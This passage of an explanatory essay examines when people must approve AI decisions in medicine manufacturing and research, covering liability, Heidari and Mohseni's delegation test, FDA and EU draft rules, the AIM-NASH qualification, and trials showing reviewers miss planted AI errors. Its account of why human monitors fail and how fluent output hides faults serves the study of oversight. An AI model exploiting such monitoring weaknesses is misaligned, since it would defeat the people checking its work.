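This is a strong objection to signatures that exist mainly to give investigators a name. It is a weaker objection to human accountability in general, which Elish considers reasonable because machines cannot answer to society as people can. A qualified person can refuse to certify a batch and, unlike the Air France crew, usually has more than a few minutes to decide. But if she has no time to read the records, or cannot understand why the AI passed a batch, she is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. Accountability is a reason to have a person approve every output only if that person has enough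 time, information and authority to refuse.

### Making the company or the developer liable

A legislature could also drop the requirement that a person sign, and make an organisation pay for any harm. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that the law can already hold corporations responsible for damage they cause. A company often has more control than the person who signs, because it chooses the AI system and decides how many people check it. It can also compensate patients.

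This option also avoids much of the responsibility gap. Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, but someone can be legally responsible without being morally responsible. The law can make a manufacturer pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and insurance can spread the cost. Patients would then receive compensation even if no individual deserved blame.

However, compensation doesn't explain what happened. A company can answer questions only through its staff, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that none of them is clearly responsible. A company may also treat damages as a cost of doing business, or go bankrupt before it pays. In an extreme case, there may be nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI systems that have no identifiable owner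 and trade shares from accounts they control, though this problem is unlikely to arise with a licensed medicine manufacturer.

One reason to hold the developer liable is that it is best able to correct the model. But a developer that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a factory uses it to judge batches, so it would be unwise to relieve the factory of liability.

An organisation and a named person can both be answerable, as they are for a medicine batch in the EU. Accountability requires only the organisation, but it also helps to have a named person approve the process, because investigators can question that person and a professional body or regulator can discipline them.

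### Value judgements

The argument from value judgement is different because it would apply even if the machine never caused an accident:

1. To accept a risk on behalf of patients or the public, somebody must decide how much benefit justifies how much harm.
2. Accuracy measures whether predictions come true, and no outcome can show that this balance was correct.
3. The authority to set the balance belongs to the people affected, or to those who legitimately act for them.
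4. Therefore, greater accuracy does not give a machine the authority to accept the risk.

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the antibiotic will cure nine in ten infections that nothing else can treat, and will permanently damage the hearing of one patient in fifty. An ethics committee or a regulator can use both numbers, but still has to judge whether that much hearing loss is acceptable.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that human deliberation would still be needed even if an AI could learn perfectly what people value. They say people partly form their values by deliberating, and that the process gives the result its authority. Even if a machine could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote.

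The analogy works best for large public choices, such as which diseases to study. Few people expect a vote on each laboratory test. Heidari and Mohseni agree that communities can delegate routine choices as long as people set the standards, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject them.

A machine can apply a value judgement that people have already made. The designers of the lung cancer program in Matthias's example accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Once the right people have chosen that balance, a person who approves each diagnosis adds no new value judgement. Similarly, most batch decisions compare a product with a specification that regulators have already accepted. So this argument mainly supports having a person or committee approve the process. It also supports having someone approve an individual output when that output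 raises a new question of acceptable risk, as a first human dose does.

### Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegation

Heidari and Mohseni use the point about values in a broader argument about scientific research. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than human researchers, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. They do not assume that it shares human goals. Their argument can be set out like this:

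1. One indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values.
2. A correct answer does not meet this aim if no human can explain or challenge it.
3. Therefore, researchers should not delegate work in a way that erodes human understanding or human control over the purposes of research, even if AI does the work better.

In one thought experiment, an oracle correctly answers any question but never explains itself. People would be right to use a vaccine it provided, but nobody would know why the vaccine worked, and research would stop if the oracle disappeared.

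They define understanding as the ability to explain a claim, assess it critically, and carry on the work without depending on a particular AI system. No single scientist needs to understand everything, but the community's human members must together hold that understanding and pass it on. They give three reasons to value it: it is good in itself, it lets people detect and correct failures, and a society cannot govern what it cannot contest.

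From this they derive a two-part test:

- **Human understanding:** researchers may delegate a task only if their community can still make sense of the results, defend them and challenge them without relying on the AI, and will keep the skills that this takes.
- **Human direction:** accountable humans must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. The public and its institutions have authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers have authority over the scientific process.

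Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research. They describe the results as defaults that each field can adapt.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and hypotheses | Suggest candidates | A named researcher answers for each question pursued |
| Choosing methods | Propose and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
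| Investigation | Do steps that contribute little to understanding, such as screening papers for a review | Steps that produce the understanding, such as an ethnographer's contact with participants |
| Validation | Check results extensively and fix errors | Researchers understand the work, and any fix that affects a result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | A named author makes and answers for the final judgement |
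| Writing | Expand and polish an argument | Authors develop the argument and can defend every claim |
| Evaluation by others | Check statistics, code and references, and replicate results | A reviewer known to the editor judges the central argument |
| Supervision | Help trainees more as their competence grows | Trainees first learn the core skills without AI |

Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before consulting an AI. The recommendations therefore rely where possible on things others can check, such as whether the researcher can defend the work without AI in a talk or an examination. Heidari discloses that Claude, an AI model, suggested the wording of the two-part test and that she adopted it with minor changes. Her standard allows this as long as the authors can explain and defend the test.

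A result can be correct before anyone understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. A computer check can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians may still not know why the theorem is true. Heidari and Mohseni call these results *verified* and reserve *understood* for those that people can also explain, defend and contest. They want papers to label which results are verified and which are understood, and to say when an argument relies on a result that nobody understands. They also want funders to pay people to work on understanding verified results, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

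They also answer several objections. Scientists have always relied on experts they cannot check, but a human expert understands the matter and can answer questions about it. An AI might one day join the scientific community, but its understanding would not help people govern their own affairs unless people shared it. Science has lost skills before, as when software replaced hand calculation, but the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. AI can take over both a task and the work of checking it without any human keeping the knowledge.

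Part of Heidari and Mohseni's case would weaken if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims, because people would then have less need of their own understanding to catch errors. Understanding would still be valuable for its own sake and for self-government, so Heidari and Mohseni expect their argument to hold even if the flaws of current systems are fixed.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which someone who values research mainly for its cures may reject. The test is also hard for a single laboratory to apply, because the field loses almost nothing when one laboratory delegates its toxicology to AI, but the skill may disappear if every laboratory does. Funders, universities and journals are better placed than an individual team to prevent that.

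The framework is also limited to what scientists record as understood and does not cover which products society may use. It supports having a named researcher answer for each research question and conclusion, but it gives no reason for a person to certify every batch of an established medicine, because that certification adds little to anyone's understanding.

### One model, one mistake

The argument from shared failure concerns what happens when many organisations rely on the same system:

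1. If every factory uses one model, its blind spot affects all of them at once.
2. Independent human reviewers miss different things, so some will notice what others overlook.
3. Therefore, human reviewers can be worth keeping even if each is less accurate than the model.

Suppose a new kind of contamination reaches a hundred factories. A model they all share has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to detect it, while each factory's human reviewer has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing it. On average, one factory would miss the contamination using the model, compared with five using reviewers. But if the model can't detect it, all hundred factories miss it together. With reviewers, about 95 factories would detect it and could warn the rest.

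Using both the model and the reviewers is better still. If the model can't detect the contamination, the reviewers will still catch it in about 95 factories, provided their errors are independent. Reviewers with the same training may miss the same things. They may also copy the machine. Heidari and Mohseni cite a mammography study as evidence that people who see an AI's reading first tend to anchor their own on it. For their errors to stay independent, at least some reviewers need to judge a case before they see the AI's answer.

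Heidari and Mohseni also cite evidence that AI assistance makes people's ideas more similar, and that AI use is associated with a narrower range of scientific topics. They treat this as a reason for caution about current tools, though not necessarily future ones, since better systems might deliberately vary their assumptions.

The second reviewer does not need to be human, either. A different model would do if its errors were sufficiently independent. A company should measure that independence before relying on it, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. The reviewer also does not need to be answerable to anyone, since an anonymous reviewer would catch the same contamination. The argument therefore supports independent checks and a person who approves the process and makes sure it includes them, but it does not by itself justify a reserved decision.

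### Cases unlike the test

A model's accuracy is always accuracy on some set of cases, which leads to the last argument:

1. A test shows how well a model performs on cases similar to those in the test.
2. Research and manufacturing sometimes produce cases that are different.
3. The model may not recognise that a case is different.
4. Therefore, a person should handle unfamiliar cases.

Suppose the antibiotic factory changes its supplier, and the new ingredient contains an impurity that appears nowhere in the model's test data. A record of 99.9 per cent correct decisions would then be weak evidence that the model will judge the next batch correctly.

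The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because a person may do no better than the machine in an unfamiliar case. On Air France 447, the automation handed control to the pilots in just such a case. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over and that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. A person who sees only the strange cases may have had too little practice with ordinary ones. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people keep the skill to handle unfamiliar cases, which gives a factory a practical reason to preserve the abilities that Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to keep.

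Baum and colleagues recommend setting conditions in advance for when the AI must hand a case to a person, such as when its uncertainty passes a threshold. An uncertainty threshold will not help if the model is confidently wrong, so a factory can add conditions that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as a new supplier, new equipment or a changed recipe. A person can then approve the process and decide the exceptional cases, while routine outputs go ahead without individual approval.

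### Green's critique and the cost of delay

A good reason to keep a person in the process matters little if that person cannot do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies nevertheless make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, and they help vendors and agencies shift blame to frontline staff. Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, also said of bans on Gmail accounts that the human overseers have many cases to review and little time (summarised in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

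Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Green's evidence concerns government decisions about citizens, and a qualified person has more training and legal authority than many of the officials involved. But the burden of proof he proposes would suit medicines too. A company that counts human review as a safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers detect errors. His proposal is still a form of human control, exercised by the people and institutions that approve the process.

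Human review may also lead to deaths. If the machine is more accurate, patients who wait for a person to confirm its decision may get sicker for no benefit. A reviewer who always follows their own judgement lowers the accuracy of the final decisions to their own level, and one who always accepts the machine's answer only adds delay. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong.

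Heidari and Mohseni reply that society can use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people who rely on things they don't understand are less able to anticipate and correct the consequences. But they concede that effort spent on understanding existing results can't go toward finding new ones.

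One proposed exception would let researchers hand investigation and interpretation entirely to AI in an emergency. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must agree through a democratic process, the researchers must disclose what they have done, and the results must get priority for later study. People would still decide the purpose of the research.

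Requiring a person to approve every output risks the most delay, because patients may have to wait each time. A person can often approve the process itself before a shortage or an outbreak begins. An ethics committee also takes time to vote on a first human dose, but the company needs that vote only once for the trial, and a more accurate prediction would not settle the question the committee decides.

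## How much may AI do before a person signs?

Medicines law determines who must sign, such as the qualified person who certifies an EU batch, but mostly leaves open how much of the work behind the signature AI may do. To address this, the US FDA proposes that companies collect more evidence about a model when more depends on it. A draft annex to the EU GMP guide would bar some kinds of model from critical work and set conditions for others. Neither text was final by late October 2026.

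### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies to AI that produces information for decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers the FDA's own decisions and those that companies make under its rules, such as whether vials meet their specification. It excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the software that picks a bacterium for the antibiotic project. It also excludes AI that drafts a submission, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

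The FDA wants companies to establish a model's *credibility*, meaning trust in its performance that rests on evidence. Credibility always relates to a *context of use*, which is the stated role and scope of the AI system in answering a particular question. A company therefore cannot show that a model is credible in general. The draft sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
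2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Model risk in step 3 is the risk that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical medicines.

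| | Drug A: monitoring after a dose | Drug B: filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours | Each vial of the injectable drug must contain the right volume |
| Question | Which participants are at low risk and can go home? | Do the vials meet the volume specification? |
| What the AI does | Predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Judges the fill level of every vial from images |
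| Other evidence | None | Staff measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The vial model inspects every vial and staff measure only a few, but the model's influence is low because the release does not depend on it alone. The consequence of being wrong stays high because the FDA rates it regardless of how the company uses the model. Extra evidence can therefore reduce a model's influence, but not the consequence.

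The draft does not settle whether a human reviewer also reduces the model's influence. The vial example suggests that it depends on what evidence the reviewer adds. Measuring a sample can reveal a wrong volume whatever the model concluded. A doctor adds evidence if she examines the participant or orders another blood test, but not if she only reads "low risk" on a screen and approves the discharge.

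The plan in step 4 describes the model, its data and how the company will test it. The test data must be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial or different batches. The FDA may want little of this detail for a low-risk model and all of it for a high-risk one, which must also meet stricter performance criteria. If a human is in the loop, the company should test how the person and the AI perform together. The model's score alone does not predict the final decisions, because a reviewer can correct a mediocre model's errors or be misled by even a good model.

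If a company's evidence falls short in step 7, it can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that limit the risk, or change its modelling approach. If none of these is enough, it must revise or abandon the context of use. The sponsor of Drug A, for example, could let the model propose which participants are low-risk, but send them home only after a second, independent test.

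The FDA's draft excludes no type of model. Even for models that keep adapting during manufacturing, it recommends that companies monitor them and decide in advance what will trigger a new test.

The FDA marked the guidance "Not for implementation" in March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 22 October, still described it as a draft. A final version may have a different title, since RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official documents.

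Staff changes could slow the work. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by July. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led AI work across the agency.

Companies have reason to follow the draft anyway, because a sponsor that skips the seven steps may still have to answer the same questions from a reviewer. When the FDA announced the framework, it said the framework was consistent with how its staff already reviewed applications that involve AI. The agency had received more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016, according to an FDA bulletin.

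### Which models the EU draft would exclude

Draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, applies to AI in critical manufacturing work, meaning work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It requires models to be static, meaning they do not learn from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. These conditions rule out adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models.

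A fixed image classifier could therefore inspect the antibiotic's tablets. A language model could summarise a staff meeting, but it could not decide whether a production-line fault had affected a batch.

The draft does not explain the exclusion, but its other clauses rely heavily on testing, and testing is only useful if the model in the factory still behaves like the model in the test. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a trade commentary, identifies four controls in the draft that a manufacturer could hardly apply to a language model bought from a supplier:

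- The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data, but it cannot inspect the huge collection of text on which the supplier trained the model.
- It must record which features of the data led to a decision. A language model can produce a plausible explanation, but the explanation is only more output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.
- It must log the model's confidence where applicable. A language model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false.
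- It must detect unauthorised changes to the model, but the supplier may alter a model that runs on its own servers.

These are better reasons for caution than the possibility that a language model will answer the same question differently each time. As Drapeau points out, medicine factories already rely on variable things, such as biological tests and people, and control the variation with procedures, training and monitoring. A deterministic model can also be inaccurate, and may accept the same cracked tablet every time. A manufacturer that ran a frozen language model on its own computers would avoid the fourth problem, but probably not the first three.

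### The conditions for the remaining models

Clause 4.3 requires even a static, deterministic model to meet acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If people do the job today, this is a test for a capability gap, and the manufacturer cannot apply it without knowing how often those people make mistakes. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured this.

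Clause 9.2 covers cases where the model is unsure. The manufacturer sets a confidence threshold, and should consider having the model mark an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. In the Pharmaceutical Online column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a compliance consultant interprets this threshold as determining which cases go to a person.

Under clause 3.3, a manufacturer may test a model less if the model only contributes to a human operator's decision. The manufacturer must then include the operator's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as in any other manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records of this work. A person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer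 has tested the model.

Pharmaceutical Online considers the operator's side of this trade harder, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft also doesn't specify how much testing a manufacturer may omit or how many errors the operator must catch to make up for it. Without those figures, a manufacturer could combine a poorly tested model with an ineffective reviewer and still appear to have followed both clauses.

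### A worked example: inspecting tablets

Suppose the company makes the new antibiotic as tablets and wants to use a camera and an AI model to find defective ones. All the figures in this example are invented. Each batch has 100,000 tablets, of which 200 are cracked, chipped or discoloured. Inspectors currently examine every tablet. They catch 180 of the defective ones, or 90 per cent, and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the good ones.

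The company knows these rates because it once mixed marked defective tablets into several batches and counted how many the inspectors found. To satisfy clause 4.3, the company requires the model to catch at least 90 per cent of defective tablets and to reject no more than 1 per cent of good ones. It needs both limits because a model could catch every defect by rejecting every tablet.

The model stays within the limit for good tablets. The company also tests it on 1,000 defective tablets that played no part in its training:

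| Defect | Tablets tested | Caught by the model | Model's rate | Inspectors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 600 | 588 | 98% | 90% |
| Chipped | 300 | 288 | 96% | 90% |
| Discoloured | 100 | 74 | 74% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 90% |

The model beats the inspectors overall but is much worse at finding discoloured tablets. Under draft Annex 22, manufacturers should divide the cases into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, and may set different criteria for each. This company requires 90 per cent for every type, so the model fails. After the company retrains it with more examples of discoloured tablets, the model passes a second test on new tablets.

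The company then sets a confidence threshold under clause 9.2. In the next batch, the model marks 2,000 tablets as undecided, and 30 of these are defective. It rejects 166 of the other 170 defective tablets and accepts four. An inspector examines the undecided tablets and catches 27 of the 30 defective ones. Together, the model and the inspector catch 193 of the 200 defective tablets, or 96.5 per cent.

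The inspector has looked at 2,000 tablets instead of 100,000, but nobody has looked at the four defective tablets that the model accepted with confidence. A higher confidence threshold would send more tablets to the inspector and might catch some of the four.

Suppose the company wants to save money on testing, so it tries the original model on only 100 defective tablets, and the model catches 95. The rate is again 95 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wider, running from about 89 to 98 per cent, compared with about 93 to 96 per cent for 950 out of 1,000. The company therefore cannot rule out from the smaller test that the model is worse than the inspectors. The smaller sample would also contain only about ten discoloured tablets, too few to measure the model's weakness reliably.

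The company could then rely on clause 3.3 and have the model suggest a result for each tablet while an inspector decides. It would have to monitor the inspector and keep records, and clause 10.5 might require it to have all 100,000 tablets checked. It would save on testing but little on inspection.

With the well-tested model, a qualified person can certify a batch when humans have looked at only 2 per cent of the tablets. The draft allows this because the company has tested the model, controls changes to it and monitors its performance. If the company changes the tablet's colour, it must assess whether to test the model again.

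### The dispute over language models

The consultation on draft Annex 22 ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes published in February by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting wanted a more flexible approach that would let manufacturers use language models for critical work under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the request to the colleagues revising the annex.

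ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, made a similar request in its consultation comments. It wanted the annex to set expectations for adaptive and probabilistic models instead of excluding them, and to address how and where a human in the loop should intervene. The FDA's draft shows that a regulator can write guidance this way. But a risk-based framework still needs evidence that its safeguards work, and the four controls that Drapeau discusses are hard to replace.

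The EMA's workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 centred on *guardrails*, controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. On the workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA asked whether guardrails can reliably deal with invented data, what human oversight manufacturers would still need alongside them, and whether any critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI however many guardrails and reviewers a manufacturer adds. It also asked whether guardrails might sometimes take so much effort that a manufacturer would do better not to use the model.

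At the EMA's workshop on Annex 22, experts gave their views on the first day, and the group drafting the annex met in private on the second. Speakers from industry and professional associations led all six topics, including human oversight, according to the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). They know the factories best, but many of their members would benefit from a looser rule. The EMA also invited academics and other regulators to contribute.

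Drapeau infers from the workshop that the EMA may drop the complete exclusion, but says this is his own reading. He expects that any rules allowing language models would still leave the decision to a qualified person. He proposes that the manufacturer qualify that person for one version of one system and one use, and reassess the qualification if any of these changed. Someone qualified to check a model's summaries of past deviations would need a separate qualification to check its conclusions about their causes.

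That proposal fits the logic of clause 3.3, in which a monitored person makes up for limited testing. It also shares that clause's weakness, because it depends on the person spotting the model's mistakes. Drapeau acknowledges that a reviewer sees a finished text with no reliable record of how the model produced it. He therefore suggests testing whether reviewers catch specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

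In February the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027. The inspectors' work plan, as reported in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, is to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which is consistent with publication a few months later. On 4 November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion of language models remained a proposal.

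### What the two agencies agree on

*Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026) sets out ten joint principles from the EMA and the FDA. They cover the use of AI to generate or analyse evidence, from laboratory and animal studies to manufacturing and the monitoring of medicines on sale. Several match the FDA's draft. Each use of AI should have a clear context of use, and the amount of testing and oversight should depend on the risk. Companies should assess the complete system, including how people and AI interact.

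None of the ten principles requires a person to approve an AI's output. The first calls for AI to be "human-centric by design", which it explains only as alignment with ethical and human-centric values. McGhee's *Reimagining Regulatory Operations in the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Age* summarises a talk in which Hilmar Hamann, an EMA official, presented the principles. According to the summary, the principles require AI to support human judgement and not replace it. The published principles contain no such requirement, and the regulators did not check the summary.

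The EMA (2026) aims to complete more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027 and is compiling a shared glossary with the FDA. It also plans to consult on guidance on using AI to monitor side effects. In early results from a survey about that guidance, regulators and companies ranked human oversight as the most important topic.

### One pathologist in place of a panel

Both agencies have already approved one AI tool for a defined role in clinical trials. AIM-NASH, developed by PathAI, scores liver biopsies from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease. The tool is also called AIM-MASH because doctors now call the disease MASH instead of NASH.

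In these trials, a pathologist looks at a slice of liver under a microscope and grades four features: fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells (called ballooning) and scarring. The grades help determine who may join the trial and whether the medicine worked. Pathologists often disagree, particularly about inflammation and ballooning, so many trials have two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements.

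The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in mid-stage and late-stage trials. That pathologist replaces the usual panel, in which two pathologists read every biopsy and a third reads it if they disagree.

The remaining pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to assess and looks for anything else of note. They then review the tool's output and accept or reject each of its four scores. The approval covers only slides from one model of scanner. The EMA describes the tool as a supplement to the pathologist, not a substitute.

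The FDA (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had also qualified AIM-NASH, which it called the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. Pathologists must review the image of the whole slide and the AI's output before they accept or reject the scores, and they remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. The FDA did not specify in the announcement how many pathologists a trial needs.

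PathAI trained the underlying model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool*. To validate the tool, PathAI used a panel's verdict as the correct answer. It then compared how closely the tool's scores matched that verdict with how closely individual pathologists working without the tool did. The final clinical study tested the tool as it was intended to be used.

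The studies measured agreement with a statistic called *weighted kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

With the weights PathAI used, a difference of two grades counts twice as much as a difference of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if two readers differed by an average of 0.4 of a grade, and chance alone would produce an average difference of one grade, kappa would be 0.6.

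In the clinical study, scores made with AIM-NASH were no worse than individual pathologists' scores at matching the panel on fat and scarring, within a margin set in advance. They matched the panel better on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists vary most. The FDA describes its evidence more cautiously, saying that pathologists who used the tool matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

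These results compare the tool more directly with one unaided pathologist than with a panel. The study counted the panel's verdict as correct, so it could not have shown that one pathologist using AIM-NASH was more accurate than the panel. The case for replacing the panel with one pathologist using the tool therefore also depends on consistency. Reuters reports that the EMA's committee found less variability with the tool than with the usual consensus of three pathologists. PathAI also submitted published reanalyses of completed trials, and the EMA concluded that the tool had made the trials' results clearer without introducing bias.

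The pathologist is needed for both reasons that can apply to any human review. AIM-NASH supplies only the four scores, so the pathologist has to check whether the sample is usable and look for other abnormalities. Someone must also take responsibility for the interpretation, and the regulators have assigned this to the pathologist. A better model might take over the checks, but a trial that let it issue scores without a pathologist would fall outside both qualifications.

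The EMA's qualification applies only to the current, locked version of AIM-NASH. If PathAI makes a minor change, a company that used the tool in its trials must document the change when it applies to sell its medicine. After a major change, such as training on a substantial amount of new data, PathAI may need to have the tool qualified again.

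## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A European medicines manufacturer built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are incidents where production departs from the approved procedure. The tool read a description of each incident, asked the person who reported it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and corrective action. Each rating then went to the quality team for approval.

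During a periodic review, the manufacturer compared several months of the tool's ratings across sites. The tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some deserved a high rating. It had been trained on records from a factory that made sterile products, but this site packaged medicines. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a lower rating when they were missing.

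Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. Pharmaceutical Online published the case in November 2026, in a column by a consultant who had advised the manufacturer. The manufacturer now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at any site that its training data does not cover.

One consultant's account of an unnamed client can't show how often this happens. To judge its own reviewers, a company needs to know their *catch rate*, the share of wrong AI outputs they detect. When a person reviews the AI's work because of a capability gap, the review gives little protection if the catch rate is low.

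### Why reviewers miss errors

The original argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which called monitoring automated process plants and aircraft "an impossible task" for their operators. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. An operator who can't keep up with the computer's decisions can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was not good enough for the job, it is not a good test of the results either.

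The people who approved the deviation ratings were in a better position, because they could have rated each incident themselves. But a single rating gave them little reason for suspicion without other information, such as how the tool had rated the site's other incidents or where its training data came from. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in process plants, where automatic control can compensate for a fault and so hide it until nobody can correct it. A well-written AI report can also hide a fault, because the text reads just as smoothly where the analysis is wrong.

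Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss the AI's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. An approver who sees an incident labeled "low risk" may also assume it is minor.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises later research finding that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to someone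 reading documents, who can set their own pace and take breaks. But reviewers may still catch a smaller share of a better AI system's errors, because they see so few that they stop expecting any.

The last difficulty is the number of reports. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend 20 minutes on each of 18 reports. If an AI system raises the number to 72, the reviewer has five minutes for each, unless the company hires more reviewers or leaves some reports unread.

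### What doctors did with wrong advice

The most direct experiments come from clinical practice, where researchers can plant an error in an AI's advice and know the correct answer. Diagnosing a written case with AI advice is similar to checking an AI's interpretation of an experiment, but the effect of wrong advice may be larger or smaller in a laboratory.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three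 of the six cases. The doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the errors scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This shows that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among trained doctors who were free to ignore it. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from bad advice misleading doctors. A doctor who rejected all three wrong recommendations would still have lacked the help that the other group got from the right ones.

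*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

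In these experiments, the AI was wrong in three of six cases in Pakistan and on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more often than a company would tolerate in a working system. Reviewers of a working system have less reason to expect an error, so they may do worse. But they may also know their system's weaknesses or be able to ask a colleague.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), found a way to reduce the harm. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores. This group did 7.6 percentage points better on diagnostic reasoning than doctors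 who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

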